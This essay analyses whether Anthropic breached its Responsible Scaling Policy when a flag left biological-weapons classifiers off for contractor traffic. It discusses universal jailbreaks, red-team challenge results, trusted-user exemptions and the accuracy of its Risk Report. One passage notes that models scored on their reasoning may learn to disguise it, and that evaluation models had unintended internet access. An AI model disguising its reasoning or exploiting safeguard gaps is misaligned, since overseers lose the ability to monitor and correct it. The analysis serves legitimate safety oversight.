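It is harder to place contractors among the external users ("our users and customers") and internal users ("our employees") that Anthropic named in the policy. "Our users" fits best, since contractors do use the models. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant that contractors belong to neither group and that it owed no safeguards on their conversations, though a very literal reader could interpret the policy that way. Under that reading, Anthropic could exempt any number of people from the standard by paying another firm to hire them.

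If contractors were external users, the full standard applied to them unless they qualified for its exception for trusted users. If they were internal users, the policy still required safeguards. According to the policy's changelog, version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed different safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. Anthropic would not demand intensive red-teaming for these, but would "instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring".

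The changelog has less authority than the policy itself, and section 4.1 has no separate criterion for employees. But the changelog is Anthropic's own explanation of what it meant to require. Contractors also lacked the substitute protections, because vendors' screening was weak and reviewers received no alerts.

Some contractors may have talked to models that were still in training. Anthropic could argue that an unfinished model is not a "deployed system", the phrase it used in several of the criteria. But the changelog's mention of safety testing suggests that the standard applied to some use before release, so it is unclear whether it covered unfinished models. This question does not affect Opus 4 and other models that Anthropic had already released.

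### How Anthropic argued that it met the standard

Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to argue in a written report that its safeguards met the standard. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the redacted public version. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that there are several reasonable ways to read the standard and sets out its own. Under that reading, it had to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path, however unlikely, or to make its defences perfect.

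Anthropic worried most about a threat actor who gets persistent guidance from a model by asking dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such a person would probably need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in a field. The classifiers were meant to make these jailbreaks much harder to find, and Anthropic described them as "central" to its protections.

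At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. This helps Anthropic's defence, because if Anthropic could meet the standard with no classifiers for chemical weapons, the standard can't have required classifiers everywhere. But Anthropic had chosen which threats to cover first and said so publicly, and it made no such choice about contractor traffic.

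Section 4.1 lists seven criteria, all of which Anthropic had to satisfy to make its case.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What it cited in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had sufficiently mapped the ways to misuse the deployed system catastrophically | Work with outside experts, with the details kept internal |
| Defence in depth | Build a series of layers, each meant to catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, classifiers, later monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks |
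| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from generally accessible systems | Tests of earlier and pre-release classifiers |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it would find and fix compromises promptly | Quick retraining of classifiers against new jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and define a process for regular review | A list of changes to watch for, and monitoring of traffic |
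| Trusted users | Set criteria for reducing safeguards, and demonstrate that other controls give equivalent assurance | Manual vetting and continued monitoring of exempt users |
| Third-party environments | Document how models meet the other criteria in partners' systems | The same classifiers and access controls across environments |

### Layers, tests and partners' systems

Claude's training to refuse, which was already part of ASL-2, was the only front-line safeguard left on contractor traffic. Contractors were therefore using the model with roughly ASL-2 protection, although it needed ASL-3.

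The missing classifiers were a strong safeguard. In Anthropic's tests before launch, they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. Without them, only the model's refusals stood in the way of a contractor who tried the same techniques.

Section 4.1 does not mention classifiers, so Anthropic was free to protect contractor traffic by other means. It paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and hired firms to look for them on public forums and black markets, but neither measure was likely to reveal that a whole platform had no classifiers to jailbreak. Anthropic could reply that the "defence in depth" criterion applies to the system as a whole, and that the public product had every layer in place. That is a fair reading of the criterion taken alone, so the criterion is a weak basis for calling the gap a breach.

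The red-teaming criterion favours Anthropic more clearly because it covers only "generally accessible systems". Anthropic's evidence included a public challenge in which people tried to get past earlier classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. The public could not use the contractor platforms, so the missing classifiers there do not undermine this result. But the challenge tested people facing classifiers, so it can't show that contractor access was safe without them. For systems with restricted access, Anthropic had said it would rely on access controls and monitoring.

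It is unclear whether the criterion on third-party environments applied. It most naturally refers to systems through which other companies offer Claude to customers, but could extend to a data vendor's platform. Anthropic stated in May 2025 that its classifiers were "consistent across environments". If vendors hosted any of the human feedback work, that statement was wrong about their platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the separate API-key incident in a vendor's environment, so vendors may well have hosted some of the human feedback work too.

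### Threat modelling

In its public safeguards report, Anthropic considered seven ways that a threat actor might get persistent help. The actor could use a publicly known jailbreak, find a private one, or get one from someone else. They could steal the model's weights, use weights that someone else had stolen and released, or ask questions that looked harmless. The seventh way, which was the most similar to the gap, was to exploit an exemption for trusted users, either by getting approval as a trusted customer or by abusing another customer's access, for example with a stolen API key.

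Anthropic considered this last route unlikely because of its vetting process, monitoring of exempt customers, watch for leaked keys and security requirements. Contractors had not gone through that vetting, and alerts from their traffic led to no action. Without those two protections, Anthropic had little basis for calling the route unlikely for contractors.

Anthropic may have considered contractors in an unpublished document, since its detailed threat models are internal, but this seems unlikely. Its first Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to a later correction quoted by The Next Web. That report is from February 2026, the month version 2.2 expired.

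Whether the omission counts as a failure depends on how obvious the route was. No threat model includes everything, and the criterion requires only that Anthropic map the routes "sufficiently" and revise the map as necessary. If Anthropic had missed an unusual attack, it could reasonably say that it had met the criterion.

But this route closely resembled the danger Anthropic had described. Anthropic wrote in its changelog entry of 14 May 2025 that its CBRN-3 threat models "entail large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". Tens of thousands of contractors had open-ended access without classifiers. Their models were not completely unguarded, since Claude was still trained to refuse. Anthropic warned that same month, though, that many widely known jailbreaks could defeat refusals on most AI models without such classifiers. A contractor might have found one of these jailbreaks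 by searching the internet.

The gap also lasted long enough for the kind of project Anthropic feared. When Anthropic defined CBRN-3, it had in mind attackers with funding and up to a year to spend. The contractor platforms lacked biological weapons classifiers for about nine months under version 2.2 alone.

Anthropic measured added harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023, so Claude's help could still count as adding harm even though other companies' 2025 models could have answered some of the same questions.

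Anthropic probably failed the threat-modelling criterion, though the word "sufficiently" leaves real room to disagree. Human feedback was a routine and very large use of its own models, so Anthropic should easily have thought to include it.

### Remediation and monitoring

To meet the remediation requirement, Anthropic had to show that it would identify and fix any compromise promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expected to fix many compromises within one to ten days. It could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in an hour or two, though deploying it might take days. If Anthropic learned of a change that weakened its case, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days.

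All of these timetables start when Anthropic learns of a problem. Anthropic did well by that measure, because it found the gap and closed it in the same month. But the criterion also covers finding problems, and Anthropic did not find this one at any time while the ASL-3 safeguards were in force under version 2.2.

The gap may count as a "compromise", even though nobody had attacked the system and a wrongly applied flag is not a jailbreak. The criterion extends to "other attack pathways", and Anthropic wrote in the safeguards report that it would treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

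In that report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A footnote covers a case even closer to the gap, in which output classifiers are down and harmful questions get answered as a result. Anthropic wrote that it would consider this "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period when such jailbreaks were available. It expected such events to be rare, but for contractors the classifiers were down every day of the gap.

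The footnote's condition, that harmful questions got answers, may not apply, since staff found only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. But the comparison suggests another defence. One day in five to ten would add up to four to eight weeks over the nine months, during which anyone with an account might have got around the classifiers. If Anthropic could accept that much exposure for the general public, perhaps it could also accept constant exposure for a much smaller group hired by vendors.

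Measured as people multiplied by days, the gap might well have been the smaller exposure. But Anthropic was mainly concerned about guidance that continued for weeks or months. A jailbreak that stops working after a day interrupts a project, while a contractor could have carried on. Jailbreaks also tend to make answers worse. In the chemical weapons challenge, successful jailbreaks averaged lower scores than a model without safeguards on seven of the eight questions, though Anthropic thinks this was largely because participants moved on once an answer was good enough to pass. Someone who didn't need a jailbreak would have avoided whatever part of that loss the jailbreak itself caused.

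Anthropic has a better defence under the monitoring criterion, at least on paper. It had to say in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable and define a process for checking it, and it did both. In the safeguards report, it promised to take an inventory of its deployed models "across different surfaces", meaning the places where people could use them, and to assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, later monitoring and rapid response on each. It also promised to test whether its safeguards performed consistently across "product surfaces".

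A platform for contractors is a surface in the ordinary sense, but it isn't a product. If the inventory was meant to include it, Anthropic either didn't do the check there or did it badly. If not, the process left out all of the company's human feedback work from the start. Either way, Anthropic's review process did not reach these users.

Anthropic listed "any necessary retention of logs" under both remediation and monitoring, but only as an example, so a missing log is not automatically a breach. It also kept the transcripts, though not the classifier alerts. Anthropic clearly failed to meet the remediation and monitoring criteria if they required safeguards that worked in practice, but this is much less clear if they required only a credible plan.

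### The exception for trusted users

The case for a breach is clearest under section 4.1. The policy let Anthropic give some people a version of a model with fewer safeguards, but this section set conditions for doing so, and the contractors' access did not meet them. Anthropic first had to establish criteria for when reduced safeguards were appropriate, and then demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Its examples of such controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response procedures.

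In May 2025, Anthropic said that it manually vetted exempt users and required them to have a legitimate business need. It said it would give "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions" to organisations with which it had an established relationship. Monitoring would continue, and Anthropic could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

The contractors' exemption was very different. It covered everyone on the platforms, whether or not their task required it. Monitoring did not work as promised because alerts went unrecorded, so Anthropic had no way to notice suspicious use and turn the classifiers back on in response.

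Anthropic has a serious reply only on vetting. It gave exemptions to organisations, and presumably did not interview every scientist at an approved laboratory. A data vendor is also an organisation with an established relationship to Anthropic, and even ASL-2 required regular reviews of vendors' security. Anthropic could therefore argue that the vendor was the trusted user and that it was reasonable to let the vendor screen individuals.

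This might have worked if Anthropic had examined the vendors' hiring and found it strict enough. But The Next Web quotes Anthropic as later admitting that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable threat actors. There is also no sign that Anthropic assessed the vendors for this purpose before the gap. It would have had little reason to, since it did not know that their workers were exempt. A check on a vendor's computer security would show little about whether it would hire someone who wanted to make a weapon.

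To be "equivalent", the other measures would also have had to stop or expose misuse about as reliably as the classifiers did. Claude's refusals can't count as the substitute, since customers had them too. Stored transcripts that nobody had a reason to read, combined with hiring checks that often could not stop the relevant people, fall well short of that standard.

A flag probably exempted the contractors by mistake, without anyone deciding to trust them with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could therefore say instead that it never used the exception, but this doesn't help its case. The exception is the only part of section 4.1 that provides for giving some users fewer safeguards than others. If it did not apply, the contractors should have had the ordinary protections, and they didn't.

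### Whether a good-faith decision was enough

A more general defence is that the standard, read narrowly, only required a decision before release. Anthropic promised to "evaluate whether the measures we have implemented make us robust" to persistent misuse. Seven criteria set out what it needed for "the required showing", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made "the ultimate determination". Anthropic wrote its report, the two officials approved the safeguards, and nothing suggests that they did so in bad faith. If the duty ended there, a fault that nobody knew about could not break it.

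This reading makes the standard almost worthless, because Anthropic could have switched off every classifier the day after approval and still have complied. It also fits badly with the rest of the policy. The opening summary commits Anthropic not to deploy dangerous models "unless we have implemented" adequate measures, and Section 6.1 also allows deployment above the threshold only if the required safeguards are in place. The later duty to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year included confirming their "sound implementation", so Anthropic clearly expected them to be running.

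A milder version of the defence is more persuasive. No standard of this kind can require every safeguard to work at every moment, and the criteria on monitoring and remediation would be pointless if Anthropic expected nothing to go wrong. When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic said that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it hoped to learn and debug quickly. If the classifiers had failed for an afternoon and engineers had restored them that evening, calling this a breach would be unreasonable.

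The gap was a different sort of failure. It began when the safeguards did and outlasted version 2.2, so the classifiers never covered contractor traffic under that version. Anthropic had argued in its safeguards report against reading the standard to require "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. But running existing classifiers on contractor traffic was not such a measure, since Anthropic managed it in the month it found the fault.

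Anthropic's past practice also counts against the idea that good faith is enough. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic listed cases in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements. These included the evaluations that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic listed these cases even though it judged that they all posed minimal risk and did not suggest that anyone had acted in bad faith. By that measure, 11 months without a central safeguard on contractor traffic should also count as falling short, even if no harm resulted.

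Version 2.2 did give Anthropic one more possible defence. Under a footnote, where the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", the company will follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and will aim to clarify the wording in the next update. The status of contractors seems to be just this sort of ambiguity. Either official could reasonably have decided, for example, that contractors count as internal users.

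But that decision would still have required Anthropic to have access controls and monitoring for them. The footnote also concerns how the company will act when it faces an unclear rule, and there is no sign that either official considered this rule while the classifiers were off. To use the footnote now, Anthropic would have to make that judgement retroactively. Anthropic was stricter with itself in its 2024 review, which listed among its shortfalls a change to an evaluation that broke the rules only on one possible reading of an ambiguous passage.

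### What kind of breach it was

The text best supports the conclusion that Anthropic failed to meet a written requirement of version 2.2. This conclusion is fairly firm for the trusted-user criterion, because contractors had fewer safeguards than other users, the remaining controls were not equivalent, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own later findings about the vendors. It is reasonable but more open to dispute for threat modelling and remediation, where words like "sufficiently" and "promptly" leave room for judgement. For monitoring, it depends on whether the policy required Anthropic only to define a process or to have one that worked.

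There is also good reason to think that Anthropic approved the release of Opus 4 partly on the basis of false information. It stated in its public reports that it exempted users only after vetting them, which was untrue of the contractors from the first day. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had presumably relied on the same information. The error did not affect the evidence about the public product, and if they had known of the fault, they would probably have corrected the flag and released the model anyway. The unredacted safeguards report might describe the contractor platforms more accurately, so the conclusion that the approval relied on false information is somewhat less certain.

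Nothing in the public record shows that anyone knowingly ignored the rule. Somebody built a flag that turned off the classifiers, and somebody may have applied it to the platforms knowing what it did. But that person may not have known that contractors would be affected or that the policy applied. Anthropic's quick repair in April 2026 also fits an accident better than a decision to tolerate the gap.

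The first of these conclusions could change if a document from before April 2026 showed that Anthropic had assessed the vendors and judged their controls equivalent to the classifiers. Anthropic would still have to explain how it reached that judgement, given that it later found the vendors' screening so weak.

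## Did it break the rewritten policy that took effect in February 2026?

The last five to nine weeks of the gap fell under version 3.0 of the policy and, from 2 April, version 3.1. It is harder to show that the missing classifiers broke these versions, because Anthropic had replaced most of its detailed safeguard requirements with a duty to report on its safeguards. The first of those reports, the Risk Report of February 2026, is more likely to have broken the policy, because its account of who could use Claude without the classifiers left out the contractors.

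### What kind of promise Anthropic now made

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, largely regardless of what other companies did. When it announced the rewrite, it argued that it could no longer promise this for much more capable models. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also argued that no single company could provide some of the strongest protections, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

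Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies might have helped, but more powerful models were out by the time the studies finished. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act.

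None of these arguments justifies loosening the existing protections against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, and it credited the old policy with pushing it to build the classifiers.

The core of version 3.0 is a table of dangerous capabilities. For each one, Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The Frontier Safety Roadmap adds goals for improving safeguards, and the Risk Reports describe current safeguards and the remaining risk. Some of the duties most relevant to the gap are much stronger than others.

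| Subject | Anthropic's wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers | "will maintain or improve" | A commitment on the best reading, though listed among plans |
| Continuing to meet the industry-wide standard on non-novel weapons | "expect to" | A plan, with no guarantee |
| Reaching the goals in the Roadmap | "not hard commitments" | Public goals |
| Making a strong argument that neither product users nor thieves of model weights will become much more dangerous | "should" | A recommendation to all developers |
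| Describing each covered model's safeguards in a Risk Report | "will document" | Binding |
| Keeping later practice in line with that description, or reporting the difference | "will" | Binding, but Anthropic can comply by reporting |
| Having staff review each Risk Report and senior officials approve it | "will" | Binding |

### Whether keeping the classifiers was still a commitment

Anthropic wrote that it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against non-novel weapons. It listed classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, access controls for trusted users who were exempt from the classifiers, and several ways of looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic could change the details as long as the measures stayed at least as strong.

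A footnote makes this promise less certain. It says the column "summarizes commitments" from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents, and adds no separate plans. No other section of version 3.0 requires classifiers, so the commitment must come from a related document, most obviously either the May 2025 announcement of the ASL-3 protections, to which the table links, or the Risk Report. If it comes from the Risk Report, the promise to keep the classifiers is only as strong as the duty to follow that report or disclose departures from it.

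Appendix B somewhat supports the stronger reading. In it, Anthropic explains that it no longer uses ASLs to specify what future models will need, because fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. It still uses the term for the safeguards "that we maintain for existing AI models". ASL-3 therefore remained the label for the protections on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable public model in February 2026. But Anthropic is describing a practice there, and it does not say what would follow if it failed to maintain that practice.

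Anthropic also dropped the seven criteria for an adequate defence and the rule that it must treat a model as past a threshold unless it can rule that out. Both had made version 2.2 easier to enforce. The promise to "maintain" the protections partly makes up for the missing rule, because it implies that they are already in place and applies without proof that a model is dangerous.

Outside readers took the promise as firm. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI list the ASL-3 protections among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise expected the protections to keep applying to Anthropic's models generally. Anthropic encouraged this reading by describing the new policy as a set of more realistic "unilateral commitments". However, its Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the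 policy and could choose the weaker reading.

### Applying that promise to the last weeks of the gap

Even if the promise was binding, Anthropic can argue that it kept to the literal wording. To maintain something is to keep it as it was, and the classifiers had never run on contractor traffic, so nothing got worse after 24 February. The requirement that classifiers be "at least as robust" as the first ones also seems to refer to how well they resist jailbreaks, which may well have improved.

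The defence works only if the promise referred to the protections as they actually were, including a fault nobody knew about. Readers could only have understood it to mean the protections Anthropic had publicly described, which included vetting for anyone exempt from the classifiers. Contractors were exempt without that vetting, so on this more natural reading, Anthropic was not maintaining its ASL-3 protections for them.

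Anthropic could also argue that its promise did not cover contractors. Where version 3.0 mentions contractors, in a recommendation about AI that can automate research, it groups them with employees as insiders. That recommendation also distinguishes internal tools from "product surfaces", and a human feedback platform could reasonably count as an internal tool. The industry-wide recommendation on non-novel weapons covers only product surfaces and stolen weights, so Anthropic may have met it throughout the gap. But Anthropic did not limit its own promise to product surfaces, and the reference to exempt users suggests that the promise also covered access without classifiers.

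Anthropic probably did fall short of version 3.0 by not running the classifiers on contractor traffic, but the case is weaker than under version 2.2. It depends on reading a summary column as a commitment and on assuming that the protections were meant to cover everyone who could use the models. The case is weaker still for any unfinished models that contractors used, because Appendix B refers to existing models.

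Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) left this wording unchanged. It added that Anthropic might consider pausing development even where the policy did not require it, and Anthropic called the revisions mostly clarifications. Only one change has any bearing on the gap. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses and missing evidence in a Risk Report, while version 3.1 requires Anthropic only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. The February report came out before this change, so the stricter rule applied to it.

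### Whether a missing safeguard can break a reporting duty

When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep its later practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". A missing safeguard breaks this rule only if its absence departs from the description and Anthropic fails to report the departure. Such departures are generally reported in a later Risk Report.

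Anthropic's handling of another safeguard shows how this is supposed to work. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given lower priority to offline monitoring, its review of conversations after they take place, because the results were not useful enough to act on. Since Anthropic reported the change, anyone who thought it was a mistake could object.

Anthropic did not know about the gap in February, so it could not report it then. It reported the gap in August, within the six months that the policy allows between Risk Reports, which probably satisfies the rule about later deviations. But the February report may still have failed to meet the policy's requirements, because contractor traffic already differed from the report's description when Anthropic published it.

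### What Anthropic reported in February

Anthropic again wrote that it exempted users from the classifiers only after vetting them. It named two large exemptions, one for a life sciences company that could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and one for Claude Gov, a version of Claude for the US government that was open to people with Secret or Top Secret clearance. It wrote that all other exemptions applied to "a few hundred total users".

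The contractors were in none of these groups. Even if only one in ten of them was active that February, that would have been about 5,000 people, far more than a few hundred.

The contractors' lack of safeguards was a bigger problem than their number. Millions of Americans hold the clearances that Claude Gov requires, and Anthropic said it was willing to serve as many of them as it had capacity for, because the government vets them thoroughly and they can use the product only on isolated networks. The contractors were neither vetted this way nor limited to such networks.

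Anthropic had tightened its rules for exemptions during the gap. From November 2025 it stopped exempting large organisations as a whole and gave access only to employees who demonstrably needed it. It also began to assess whether an organisation's work could substantially increase the risk of harm. This weakens the argument that Anthropic could treat a data vendor as the trusted user and let the vendor choose its workers, because by February Anthropic did not allow that even for a life sciences company.

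Anthropic also said it checked coverage by keeping the inventory it had promised in May 2025 and by regularly sending the same test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. These tests could show that the classifiers worked on the public product. But unless the test prompts carried the internal-use flag, the classifiers would have screened them normally, and the tests would not have shown whether traffic with the flag was screened.

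For public safety reasons, Anthropic redacted part of the passage on exemptions. The missing text is very unlikely to mention the contractors, since Anthropic later admitted that it had not considered the human feedback platforms a source of risk, according to The Next Web.

### How Anthropic arrived at "very low"

Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It judged that its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would add little risk even if anyone could use them freely, because their abilities were limited.

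By contrast, the low risk rating for Anthropic's stronger models depended heavily on the safeguards. In an earlier trial, participants spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. That 2.53-fold improvement was not far below the 2.8-fold level that Anthropic used as a marker for ASL-3, though every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with the more capable Opus 4.6 and said it remained very uncertain how much such models would help in practice.

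The argument about safeguards largely followed the one from May 2025. It again focused on attackers who need sustained help and get it through a publicly known universal jailbreak. Anthropic had not learned of any such jailbreak since then. Testers had privately found some universal jailbreaks that took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, but most appeared to make Claude's answers worse. Anthropic thought attackers were less likely to get help by other routes. It called abuse of a trusted user's exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", for much the same reasons as before.

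Contractors did not need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, so the evidence that such jailbreaks were rare did not apply to them. Anthropic's reasons for thinking that abuse of exemptions was unlikely did not apply to them either. The total risk is at least as high as the risk from any single route to misuse, so leaving out contractors could only make the estimate too low.

Anthropic had also considered what would happen if its main assumption was wrong and a short conversation could give an attacker substantial help. It said it had no confident view on this, but noted that the classifiers were designed to block brief requests too. This argument also did not hold for contractors, because their traffic ran without the biological weapons classifiers.

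It is harder to say that the rating itself was wrong. thezvi points out that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low" from "low", so the choice is partly a matter of impression. Anthropic has since raised its February rating to "low". It is clearer that the argument for the original rating was incomplete and that some of its factual claims were false.

### An honest error or a missed requirement

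Version 3.0 does not expressly require a Risk Report to be accurate or complete. Anthropic wrote that it intends the reports to be "direct, candid, and informative about how we see the risks". A company can meet that standard with a false statement it believes to be true, and nothing suggests that the people who wrote the February report knew about the contractors' exemption.

Anthropic also promised to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. It had clearly done a lot of work on the models' abilities and on jailbreaks, but it had apparently not traced which traffic was running without classifiers, which would have been a sensible check before publishing the number of exempt users. That omission is a weak basis for finding a breach, because the policy gives capability tests as an example of such effort and does not specify how far the investigation must go.

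The list of required contents is a stronger basis for finding a breach. For each model that a Risk Report covers, Anthropic must document its safeguards and discuss how effective they are. This requirement has no exception for particular groups of users. Opus 4.6 was a public model, so the report had to describe its safeguards, and it is hard to see why that would exclude its use by contractors. Anthropic introduced the report as an assessment of its "activities as a whole", which include human feedback. The report's description of vetting and exemptions was untrue for tens of thousands of people, so Anthropic failed to document its safeguards accurately.

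The policy requires Anthropic to report "noteworthy" deviations and "material" considerations, which leaves room for small errors. Anthropic could fairly argue that any long report contains mistakes and that the policy would be unworkable if each one counted as a breach. But it had thought exemptions for a few hundred vetted people worth including, and by the same standard an exemption for a much larger group that it had not vetted was more important.

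The policy also required Anthropic's experts to draft the report, other staff to review it, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve it. Anthropic then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is no public evidence that it skipped any of these steps. If it followed them all, the February report still lacked something the policy required, but through an honest error. The yearly outside check on compliance might not treat this as a failure, because under version 3.0 it covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes".

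This conclusion would change if it turned out that no separate reviewers had examined the biology section, which would be a failure of procedure, or that someone involved had known about the exemption, which would make it hard to call the report candid.

The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic committed a more procedural breach with Claude Mythos. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of risk when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The argument depends partly on whether giving the model to selected launch partners counted as a public release, a term that Anthropic had not defined. If the argument is right, Anthropic broke the policy by failing to publish the discussion on time, whether or not its safeguards worked and its statements were true. In the case of the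 classifier gap, Anthropic published the required report, but part of it was wrong.

### The debate over the rewrite

Williams and Freund were critical of version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They feared this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after studying the text. The old promise had always included an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar safeguards, and they doubted Anthropic would really have paused. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it will not follow. They also thought the Risk Reports would make Anthropic more open, especially about models it uses only internally.

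Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, was less forgiving, saying Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She had long thought that it paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that ordinary errors in today's AI can cause. The gap involved both concerns, because an ordinary software error had disabled a protection against catastrophe.

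The gap bears most directly on Williams and Freund's criticism of self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. They compared this to a company "grading its own homework". They worried mainly about independence, since a company may judge itself too kindly or hide something embarrassing. The problem in February 2026 was more basic, because Anthropic did not know the facts it was reporting, so greater honesty would not have helped.

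This affected their own analysis. They were optimistic partly because Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. That was true of the written policy, but when they last updated their article, on 17 March 2026, the classifiers were still not running on contractor traffic. Like everyone else outside the company, they had to rely on Anthropic's description.

Outside readers can still find faults in a Risk Report's reasoning. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI evaluation group METR, concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. A careful reader of the biology section could have questioned its argument about jailbreaks in the same way. But only someone who examined Anthropic's traffic could have discovered that the figure for exempt users left out tens of thousands of contractors.

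## How did Anthropic account for the gap under the policy?

Anthropic corrected the February report. It raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked its human feedback platforms. The Next Web also quotes Anthropic as admitting that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic added that it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps.

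Anthropic has good reason to expect other unknown issues. It tries to keep a model's written reasoning out of the scoring during training, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to disguise it. According to thezvi, Anthropic believed it had removed almost all leaks of reasoning into the scoring, and then found more. He also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

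Any developer that lets its staff bypass its classifiers and runs contractors' work on the same systems could have the same fault as Anthropic. The Next Web reported that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when the gap became public. Rivals may have checked without saying so, because a company that found no such gap would have little reason to announce it.

### What "low" and "very low" mean

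The policy doesn't define either rating numerically. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to assess the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and then give an overall assessment, but it sets no scale for either assessment. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

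Anthropic's use of these terms shows how imprecise they are. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, it judged the risk of harmful behaviour by the model itself to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating stayed the same even though the risk had risen. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings to "low" because it had become less certain, though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating.

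The correction to the February biology rating could therefore mean that Anthropic now estimates a higher risk, that it is less confident in its estimate, or both. There are reasons for both, since tens of thousands of people had access that Anthropic had not counted, and discovering this made it less sure that it knew of every such group.

Anthropic does give some numbers for novel weapons, the category that the gap affected less directly. thezvi reports three estimates:

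- a 1% to 10% chance that any one threat actor attempts to make such a weapon
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases it, deliberately or by accident

For a single actor, the high estimates multiply to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade. The low estimates give 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. Ten such actors would raise these to about 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000, the ends of the range thezvi reports. He thinks the estimates are too low, and that even 2% per decade would make this an extremely important risk to contain. But these figures cover the likelihood of only one kind of catastrophe. They don't define the boundary between "very low" and "low", and they can't be applied to non-novel weapons.

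The change of rating also had no consequences under the policy, because no requirement depends on whether the risk is "low" or "very low". By contrast, if Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry's AI to be "high" and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must publish additional analysis. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

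thezvi argues that the correction makes Anthropic's other "very low" ratings in the report harder to believe, including the one for misaligned behaviour, where he would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the change as a "quiet retroactive downgrade". "Quiet" fairly describes where it appeared, in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page document. Most news coverage led with the misalignment rating, although The Next Web considered the biology disclosure more serious. But Anthropic also published the number of people and exchanges and the weakness of the vendors' screening, which a company would not do if it wanted nobody to notice.

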